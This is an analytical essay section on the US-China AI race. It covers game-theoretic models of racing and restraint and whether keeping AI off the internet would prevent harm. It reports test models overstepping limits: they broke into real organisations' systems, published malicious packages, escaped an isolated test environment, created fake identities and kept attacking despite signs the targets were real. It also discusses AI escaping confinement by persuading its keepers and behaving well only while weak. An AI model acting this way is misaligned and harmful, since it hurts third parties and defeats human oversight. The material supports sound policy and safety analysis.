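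The Cold War missile race shows how secrecy can mislead even the side that is ahead. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, encouraged the belief by boasting about production. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had four, while the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000. This is good evidence that ignorance can feed a build-up, but weaker evidence about safety, since building too many missiles is different from testing each one too little.

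Governments competing over AI are closest to the case of private knowledge, because the laboratories do not publish their strongest models. Whether more openness would make them more careful depends on how much a lead decides the race, which nobody has measured. Google's loss of its early lead to OpenAI suggests that a small lead does not yet decide much. A lead may matter more as developers learn exactly what the last steps require.

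In all these calculations each side chooses its level of safety once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop development for good. If each sees the other's decision immediately, both stop by a predictable point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. If they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, the firms may never stop, and disaster becomes certain. Their later *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

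Knowing how capable a rival is can therefore make a state reckless. Restraint is generally easier when a state knows whether its rival has stopped, but this knowledge can also backfire. When firms are unsure whether their rival is rational, being able to detect somewhat faster whether it has stopped may tempt each of them to keep going until it has seen the other stop.

### Does safety always cost speed?

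In these models, every precaution slows a developer down. One objection is that customers want reliable AI, so taking care may help a developer win. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews the relevant economics and separates accidents that hurt a firm's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers will pay to avoid the first kind, so economists often treat safety as part of a product's quality. Firms competing for the same buyers may even spend more on it than it is worth.

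Buyers have much less reason to pay to protect strangers. Pollution is the standard example. In such cases, competition can lead firms to take too little care, especially when safety research has a large upfront cost and also benefits rivals, or when a firm can earn more by investing in something else. The evidence for this is limited. One study found that firms in more concentrated industries spent more on controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it.

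A developer will lose sales if its AI deletes a customer's files, but it may lose very few if its AI helps a criminal shut down hospitals in another country. Most of the harms a treaty would be meant to prevent are like the attack on hospitals, so the argument that customers will reward safety is weakest for the most dangerous harms. Customers also can't reward safety they can't see. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the ability to check AI's work a company's "most defensible" technology, which supports the argument. But they also expect companies to find it profitable to use AI whose work nobody has checked, because the company keeps the gains while everyone shares the risk.

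The reply is stronger for governments. An army may be the first to suffer if it deploys an AI that pursues its own aims, so it has good reason to want one that obeys. Ordinary testing can show whether a system obeys in ordinary conditions, but it is much less likely to reveal a rare failure. Armed forces under a deadline may also skip tests they had planned, as they did with the V-22 aircraft.

Better safety methods may also encourage developers to go faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories during the period in which AI takes over AI research. The model starts with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which Gan borrows from a scenario and does not offer as an estimate. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the laboratories kept to the same speed, the chance would fall to 63 percent. In the model, however, the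 laboratories respond by speeding up, and the chance falls only to 66 percent.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan concludes that the audits could lower the risk without slowing the race, since each laboratory would still gain as much from getting ahead.

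### More than one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only the winner builds the AI. The previous section gave reasons to doubt this, including how quickly competitors have copied one another. In Gan's model, a laboratory that arrives late keeps a business of some value and may still win the main prize. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins that prize 55 percent of the time. If a head start mattered half as much, the chance of catastrophe would drop from 75 to 49 percent, and if it did not matter at all, to 12 percent. Laboratories that published every finding immediately would slow down even more, because none of them could get ahead. Gan notes that in practice laboratories publish late and leave things out, and that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

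Companies may even wait if they can do well by coming second. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that a first-mover advantage leads firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also delay to learn from their rivals' experiments for free.

But allowing for several developers does not always reduce the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser also runs risky tests, as both superpowers did in the space race. Each state then takes less care, because its own precautions remove only part of the danger. This version describes the United States and China better than one in which the loser never runs its AI, since both already run advanced models.

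### Who suffers in a disaster

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the 2013 model assumes a disaster would hurt every competitor equally. That assumption is fair for a system that nobody can control, but it fits a cyberattack on one country's banks less well. Developers would have even less reason to take care if the harm fell mostly on others, and more reason if it fell mostly on themselves.

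An experiment suggests that even a personal risk may not restrain people much. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a racing game in pairs. In each round, players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference.

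Players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. This resembles the laggard's behaviour in the models. But the researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed. A player in a short game also has no advisers, voters or army to consider.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) makes the strongest claim about shared disasters, that their size does not affect whether a state deploys. If a rival is going to deploy a dangerous system anyway, a state faces the same catastrophe whether it waits or goes first, so only the prize affects its choice. Tan concludes that rational states would deploy even at an expected loss, unless the law made deployers pay for the damage or the winner had to share the prize.

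The cancellation works only if the danger is the same whoever goes first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the laggard can overtake only by being less safe than the leader, which makes a disaster more likely, so the size of the disaster matters a great deal. If the laggard thinks a disaster would be five times as bad for it as a defeat, its enmity is 0.2, and a lead of 0.2 is enough for the leader to be completely safe. Tan's argument applies better to two states with equally dangerous systems, each sure that the other is about to act.

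In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a simpler choice between pausing and racing, and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They too find that the danger is greatest when the two sides are nearly level. If a catastrophe would be harmful enough, each government pauses whatever the other does. If it would be somewhat less harmful, the result depends partly on the size of the lead. The leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing, or both may prefer a joint pause to a joint race but keep racing if each doubts that the other will stop.

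## Whether rivals would rather hold back together

Whether two governments would agree to hold back depends on how each ranks four outcomes: both hold back, both race, only it races, or only its rival races. Most writers think a government would rank the last one worst. They disagree about which it would rank best, and that choice determines what a treaty has to do.

### Two games

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each state most wants to race while the other holds back. Its second choice is for both to hold back, its third is for both to race, and its last is to hold back while the other races. The table gives payoffs for two states, A and B, with A's first. The numbers are arbitrary except for their order, which defines the game.

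| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. Trust doesn't solve this, because a state that was certain its rival would keep a promise to hold back would still gain by breaking its own.

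In a *trust dilemma*, each side ranks joint restraint first and racing alone second. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a trust dilemma, a state wants to hold back if it is sure its rival will too, but wants to race if it expects its rival to race. Joint restraint and a mutual race are therefore both Nash equilibria. A treaty in a prisoner's dilemma has to remove the incentive to cheat, while one in a trust dilemma has to convince each side that the other isn't cheating.

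### How much trust restraint needs

Suppose A thinks that B will hold back with probability p. In the trust dilemma above, holding back gives A an expected payoff of 4p, and racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when 4p is more than 2 + p, so when p is above two-thirds. If each state is only 60 percent sure that the other will hold back, both race, even though both would prefer that neither did.

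The trust a state needs before it holds back depends on two possible losses. The first is what it loses by holding back while its rival races, which is the payoff from a mutual race minus the payoff from holding back alone (here 2 − 0 = 2). The second is what it loses by racing while its rival holds back, which is the payoff from joint restraint minus the payoff from racing alone (here 4 − 3 = 1). The trust needed is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, or 2/3.

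### *The Manhattan Trap*

The best-known argument that superintelligence puts states in a trust dilemma is in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). Katzke and Futerman start from, but don't defend, two assumptions made by advocates of an American race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be self-defeating, for three reasons.

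The first danger is war between great powers. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the data centres and chip factories before the system was finished, gambling that a limited attack would not bring nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid this. The rival might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or the rival might think it could still win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

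The second is loss of control. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it is more likely if the system would give its owner a decisive advantage. A lead is decisive only if the system's abilities grow too fast for rivals to follow, and methods of control would then have to keep up with that sudden growth.

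The third is concentration of power. Even if the system obeyed, the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American project to protect liberal democracy from China might therefore end liberal democracy in the United States.

The third reason is the weakest motive for restraint, because a leader who expects to be in command may not mind. The dangers behind the other two threaten any government. But the argument is conditional, and it works best against people who say their country must race because superintelligence will be decisive. A government might instead expect a large but far from decisive advantage from a system it thinks it can control. It would then have reason to race and much less to fear, and it could well be in a prisoner's dilemma.

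Katzke and Futerman also conclude that checks on a treaty could be "far from perfect" and still suffice, because joint restraint is so much better than a race. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it is more than about 11 percent sure that its rival will too. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. Both sets of numbers are invented, so the argument gives stronger support to the claim that joint restraint can be stable than to the claim that it needs little verification.

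### How large the danger has to be

Other models are meant to show when one game turns into the other. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, two countries each develop strong AI, either at a baseline pace or faster and with less care. The first to finish gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If only one accelerates, the other finishes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

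Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is larger than the shared harm, c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller they are in a trust dilemma. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. Both countries then accelerate if c is 1, but if c is 3, joint restraint is stable as long as each is at least 53 percent sure the other will hold back. In this model, the confidence each needs is the gain divided by the harm (1.6/3), so doubling the harm halves it.

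A country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, however large the cost c, because it will bear that cost either way. So the countries still need an agreement, though fear of catastrophe makes one possible here.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, starts instead from the probability of catastrophe. Each side's payoff is W for winning, −W for losing, −D for a catastrophe, and 0 if both hold back. The game becomes a trust dilemma when the probability of catastrophe is higher than W/(W + D). That threshold is 50 percent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more.

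Two governments that have only just crossed that line would want a treaty, but each would need to be almost certain that the other would keep it. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the essay's payoffs imply that each side must be 90 percent sure that the other will hold back when the chance of catastrophe is 11 percent. When the chance is 20 percent, each side need only be 44 percent sure.

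### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues add luck and a lead to the calculation. In their model, two states either pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, though they note that median forecasts of human extinction are nearer 5 percent. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing. Each side loses C in a catastrophe, so if C is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good.

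Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and luck plays a small part (technological uncertainty is set to 0.1). Each state wins half the time if both race or both pause, but a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time. With C at 3, the payoffs are as follows.

- If the rival pauses, pausing gives 0.50, and racing gives 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or about 0.33.
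- If the rival races, pausing gives −0.19 and racing gives −0.03.

A state therefore wants to do whatever its rival does, and prefers that both pause. Other values of C change the game.

| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | Best reply to a pause | Best reply to a race | Trust needed before pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | Race | No amount is enough |
| 2 | Pause | Race | 79% |
| 3 | Pause | Race | 48% |
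| 5 | Pause | Race | 20% |
| 10 | Pause | Pause | None |

The prisoner's dilemma ends once C reaches about 1.6, and above about 8.9 each state pauses whatever the other does. Both thresholds are lower if losing is more bearable, falling to about 0.8 and 5.9 when W is 0.7. They are also lower if a sprint is less certain to succeed, falling to about 0.8 and 2.2 when W is back at 1 and the uncertainty is doubled.

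A lead gives the two states different interests. If one is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than a racer gains by abandoning its precautions, it pauses once C is above about 1.4, whatever the laggard does. The laggard won't pause until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.6 the lead makes restraint easier, because the laggard can count on the leader to pause.

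In this model, a moratorium between the United States and China would depend mostly on how much the trailing country feared a catastrophe. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", put the American lead at six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). Nobody knows how to convert months into the model's units, so the figure doesn't show which situation the two countries are in.

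The model makes restraint more attractive than some treaties would. In the model, a "pause" removes all the risk, and one of the two states still wins the prize safely in the end. A ban with no end date would remove that prize, so each state's choice would depend on how much it liked the status quo. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states agree about the size of C, that they choose only once, and that the loser never builds a system of its own.

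They argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures calling for a pause, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. This is reasonable evidence of what scientists and the American public think, but much weaker evidence of what the two presidents believe in 2026.

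### Why rivals might race anyway

A government that doubts the danger assigns a low probability to catastrophe (a low C), and it faces a prisoner's dilemma or something worse. If it expects to gain more from winning than it would lose from being beaten, and C is low enough, it prefers even a mutual race to joint restraint. When both sides have this preference, game theorists call the situation *deadlock*, and no treaty can help because neither side wants one.

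Some governments may take the danger seriously and still care more about control. Catalini and colleagues say that the AI arms race can be formalised as a prisoner's dilemma, and measure a state's security as

own capability − ψ × rival's capability,

where ψ is how much the state minds its rival's progress. Since safety work slows growth in capability, they conclude that both sides cut it to the minimum.

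An example shows how much this depends on what the formula leaves out. Suppose a state gains 10 units of capability by racing and 6 by being careful, and its payoff is its own gain minus ψ times its rival's. If ψ is 2, racing alone is worth 10 − 12 = −2, joint care −6, a mutual race −10 and care alone −14, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If ψ is 0.5, both states prefer a mutual race (5) to joint care (3), so the game is a deadlock. The prisoner's dilemma appears only when ψ is above 1, meaning that a state minds its rival's gains more than it values its own.

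The formula also has no term for a catastrophe. If any racing lowered both states' payoffs by 5 units, the first example would become a trust dilemma, because joint care would still be worth −6 while racing alone would fall to −7. Catalini and colleagues leave the catastrophe out because they think states treat defeat as immediate and misaligned AI as a problem for later, but the mathematics can't show whether governments think this way.

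Tan adds that a state has a low chance of controlling a dangerous system it deploys itself, but no chance of controlling one its rival deploys first. Like Tan's argument about shared disasters, this holds only if the rival is certain to go ahead, and in a trust dilemma that is in doubt.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but with strong AI, "making it and 'firing' it are the same action," so a state that kept a treaty and was betrayed would have nothing to fire back. The essay's reply is that however bad losing is, it never turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct in its model, but a worse loss does raise the trust a state needs. If the payoff for holding back alone were −4 instead of 0 in the trust dilemma above,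 each state would have to be 86 percent sure that the other would hold back, instead of 67 percent.

A ban on connection might have the opposite effect, because it would let each side finish a system and keep it in isolation. If one side then broke the ban, the other could connect its own system. If that raised the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1, the confidence each state needed that the other would hold back would fall to 50 percent. Ash would presumably reply that the second state's response would come too late.

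Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up or stop at any time while safety research advances steadily, and suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. When the danger is low, the firms always race. When it is high, they can restrain themselves, and racing no matter what the other does is no longer stable. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Less patient firms are more inclined to race, because the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety research, so the worst of it comes late. A leader may also keep racing when safety research is very far behind, because it would lose too much by waiting for the research to catch up.

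Abraham and colleagues find something similar when countries choose in repeated rounds until strong AI arrives. The prospect of future cooperation can keep both sides restrained, provided that restraint benefits them in the meantime and strong AI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. If both governments think it is nearly here, they have little future cooperation to lose. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections can shorten a government's time horizon further, because a ruling party also wants to win the next one.

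### Which game governments think they are playing

Two countries may race because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, or because they are in a trust dilemma and distrust each other, so the race alone does not show which dilemma they face. In a trust dilemma, distrust on one side is enough to cause a race. If Beijing would hold back alongside Washington but believes that Washington will race regardless, both will race.

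President Trump's public statements suggest that he sees little danger. In September 2026, after the heads of the leading American AI companies endorsed a coordinated slowdown, he said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were raising "things that won't happen", according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). A leader who prefers joint restraint could still believe that the winner takes everything, but one who thinks a catastrophe won't happen has little reason to prefer it. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he and his allies regard safety warnings as overblown or self-serving.

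President Xi has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position with the US president's. But the Chinese experts quoted in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, see American calls for a slowdown as another way to hold China back. State media have their own reasons to publish that view. If Chinese officials share it, they might mistake a sincere offer of restraint for a trap. In a trust dilemma, that mistake can lead to a race even when both sides would rather hold back.

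In September the two governments also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November Treasury Secretary Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Both steps are compatible with a trust dilemma, but they required so little of either government that one determined to race could have taken them too.

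Private acts, or acts that put a government at a disadvantage, would be better evidence than public statements. Internal risk assessments, if they leaked, would show whether officials who dismiss the danger in public also dismiss it among themselves. If a government slowed its own laboratories after learning that its rival had slowed, that would suggest a trust dilemma, because in a prisoner's dilemma the same news would only make racing more tempting.

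A state's attitude to inspection would also help show whether it wants joint restraint. A state in a prisoner's dilemma wants to inspect its rival without being inspected. In a trust dilemma, a state gains from being inspected, because its rival will hold back only if it can see that the state is doing the same. Refusing inspection would be weaker evidence than welcoming it, since even a government that wanted joint restraint might fear that inspectors would learn its other secrets.

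## What keeping an AI off the internet would and would not prevent

Two governments that both want restraint still have to decide what to ban. A ban on connection would still let each of them build a dangerous AI, so it would protect them only if most of the harm such a system could do depends on a link to other computers. This is the third premise in the case for a ban. People could only argue about it until 2026, when AI models under test broke into the computers of real organisations and the testers published accounts.

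### Degrees of connection

Between a sealed machine and a model that anyone can download, developers use several intermediate arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who could come to harm | What the owner gives up | Whether the owner can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed machine that nobody consults | Almost nobody, unless a thief takes the model | All use of the AI | Yes |
| Sealed machine whose answers only staff read | Staff, and anyone their use of the answers affects | Sales, live information and any work the AI could do on other computers | Staff can stop asking, but can't forget what they have read |
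| Use inside a company's network | The company, and customers who run software the AI helped to write | Sales of the model, and tasks on outside websites | The company can cut the AI off, but then has to check everything it changed |
| Internet access under supervision | Anyone whose computer is online | Speed, because people have to check what the AI does | The owner can end the access, but often can't repair the damage |
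| Public service | Users, and the people they target | Little, apart from requests the developer blocks | The developer can withdraw the service, but not what users have already made with it |
| Open weights | Anyone | Control, and some income from selling access | No |

The rows are not in strict order of danger. A public chatbot that only writes text may be less able to hurt a stranger than an unreleased agent with a web browser.

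A model used only inside a company can still have many connections to the outside world. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic does not plan to release but uses "heavily" for coding, acting as an agent and generating data. If a model like that writes a flaw into a product, the flaw reaches every customer who installs the product, even if the model stays inside the company.

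Between internal use and public release, developers have added a stage that Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls "selective access". The developer gives its most capable hacking models only to defenders it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This keeps the model away from most criminals, but each approved organisation runs it in its own environment, so safety then depends on how careful dozens of security teams are.

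Publicly releasing a model's weights is the only arrangement that its owner can't even partly reverse. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), supporters see this as the main strength of open models, because no single company can decide who uses them.

### The "leakproof" ideal

Philosophers were debating whether to isolate AI well before any system needed it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considered AI that designs successively better AI until the results far exceed human intelligence. He suggested first creating such systems in virtual worlds, where they could act freely without directly affecting anything outside. Researchers would observe them in many situations before deciding whether to give them access to the real world.

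Chalmers called the ideal version, in which nothing could get out, a "leakproof singularity". He then argued that this ideal is "impossible, or at least pointless", in roughly these steps.

1. An AI is useful only if it has some effect on people. At the very least somebody has to observe it, and whatever the observer learns has already left the virtual world.
2. The people who built the barrier can also open it. They will be tempted to, since many of the benefits of an advanced AI may depend on giving it the internet and physical equipment.
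3. An AI that can talk to them can add to the temptation. It can describe the diseases it would cure, and the people who will die while its keepers hesitate.
4. Forbidding conversation isn't enough. An AI that has read human writing can work out how its observers think, and behave in its own world in ways that lead them to let it out.
5. The builders must therefore stop information from leaking in as well. Even then, a superintelligence might infer something about them from the way they designed its world.

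Today's language models don't meet the fifth condition, because developers train them on huge amounts of human writing. Disconnecting a model afterwards doesn't remove what it has learned about people.

Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence would almost certainly escape if it wanted to. His evidence that it could persuade people to release it was slight. He cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's experiments, in which one person played the AI and tried to talk another into releasing it. Such a game can show that a human guard is fallible, but not how persuasive a machine would be.

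Chalmers was more hopeful about earlier systems. He thought that if people avoided communicating with them and gave them no way to escape, there might be an initial period in which to study them before they had any control over the world. If they seemed safe, their makers could allow limited communication first and fuller access later. His argument therefore supports temporarily isolating systems not far above human ability much more than it supports a permanent ban that has to contain a superintelligence.

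### AI that only answers questions

A less extreme proposal is to consult the AI but let it do nothing else. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* defines an *oracle* as a superintelligent system designed only to answer questions, and credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong and Bostrom examined the idea with Anders Sandberg in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), before they modelled the race to the precipice. They considered physical barriers, the risk that the oracle would manipulate its users, and which questions people could safely ask. They also considered *utility indifference*, which means designing an AI to have no preference about some event, such as its owner switching it off. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

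The choice of questions matters because some answers are easier for people to check than others. If a sealed AI produces a mathematical proof, a simple program can check each step, and nobody has to trust the AI. If it produces a hundred thousand lines of software for a power grid, the engineers may understand only part of it. Once they install it, the AI has acted on the grid through them. The AI's owner could avoid this by using only answers that people can check, but would then lose much of the reason for having a system more capable than the owner's staff.

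The central difficulty with isolating an AI is that it is useful only if people consult it, and it then affects the world through them.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) adds two problems. First, an AI with harmful aims would have reason to behave well while it was weak or confined, and to pursue those aims only when nobody could stop it. Its good conduct in confinement would then be poor evidence of how it would behave outside. Second, even an honest and obedient AI that only answered questions could make its owner immensely powerful. A rival government might find an isolated AI that plans another country's wars almost as alarming as a connected one.

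### What happened when test systems reached the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most direct evidence on the third premise. Anthropic had asked its models to break into fictional companies and retrieve a hidden piece of data, and had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. The machines did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that three models had entered the systems of real organisations. It later found a fourth case, from January.

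The model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in its first review, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

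In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic said it believed the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. This strongly supports part of the premise. The instructions described a sealed simulation, but the connection was open, so the models attacked strangers during what was meant to be an exercise. The connection also let the models reach far more targets than they could have through staff carrying their answers out on paper, since no employee would try 9,000 targets by hand for one exercise.

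The incidents are weaker evidence about mass harm. The damage was limited, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had aims beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they did. The models were also trying to hack because Anthropic had told them to, and they ran without the safeguards it puts on its public products.

The models' conduct was still worrying. Mythos 5 kept asserting that it was in a simulation despite good evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time.

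Chalmers had worried that an AI in a virtual world would discover the real world outside it. These models instead mistook the real world for a virtual one. The research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its error and stopped, though in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on. Anthropic's earlier testing had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. This supports Bostrom's doubts about judging a system by how it behaves in tests, though here the cause may have been gaps in the tests rather than deceit.

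Other developers had similar incidents. OpenAI reported that one test involving its models, also run by Irregular, had reached the public internet because of a misconfiguration. Meta described its own case of a model getting out of a closed test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

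OpenAI's most serious case was different because the isolation itself failed. In July, its models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and attacked Hugging Face. The test machines must therefore have had some path to the internet, however well guarded. A computer with no network link would have had no such path, so the case is evidence against relying on software to isolate an AI, but much weaker evidence against physical separation.

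Supervised internet access also led to an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had connected some of its tests to the internet to measure what models could do with the resources a human attacker would have. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one exercise with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute's security team spotted unusual data leaving its systems on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour, but by then the agents had tried to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into an open-source project.

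A later result suggests how much more a connected system might do. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. In April, the institute had announced the first model to complete its attack on a small, weakly defended network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess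 their resilience.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. Real companies may defend themselves better, or worse if their security is weaker than the simulation's. The test also began with a model that could already send commands to the network, so it shows what an AI might do with a connection but provides little evidence about whether one could get out of a sealed machine.

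### Harm that needs no connection

Some of the most dangerous things an AI can produce are short enough to write down, such as the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in the internet's cryptography. A government could run a model on a sealed machine, ask it for such a weakness and have its own hackers exploit it. The attack would do the same harm even though the AI never touched the internet. Isolation would also do little to stop a government from using an AI to plan an invasion or design a weapon.

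Keeping an AI off the internet would make more difference against a system acting outside its owner's wishes than against one doing what its owner wants. Each harmful step would need a person to carry it out, and that person could notice something wrong, ask a colleague or refuse. People also work slowly, which limits how many places the harm can reach before somebody stops it. These protections get weaker as staff come to trust the AI and approve its suggestions without much thought.

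An isolated system can also influence its successors. If it writes the code that trains the next model, it may pass a fault to a system that its owner later connects to the internet. Isolation also offers no protection if someone steals the weights and runs them elsewhere.

The third premise therefore holds for attacks that depend on speed and on reaching many computers at once, but not for every kind of mass harm. A ban on connection would protect better against an AI that pursues aims its makers didn't intend than against misuse of an AI by the state that owns it.

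### Why an owner would connect a system anyway

Chalmers pointed out that if financial or military competition drives the development of AI, it may push developers to ignore constraints like these. Much of the pressure in 2026 is commercial. In August OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. On September 1, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, OpenAI said that Astra had reached that "critical" threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) adds that OpenAI planned to limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers at first. Selling most of the product while holding back the part that worried the company is more careful than an unrestricted release, but it shows how hard it is for a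 company to leave a finished model unused.

Armed forces want AI inside the systems they already use, and a promise to keep AI "off the internet" might not prevent this. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Militaries keep such networks apart from the public internet, so a model there is offline in the everyday sense. But it is still connected in the sense used here, and some of the computers it can reach may matter more than most websites.

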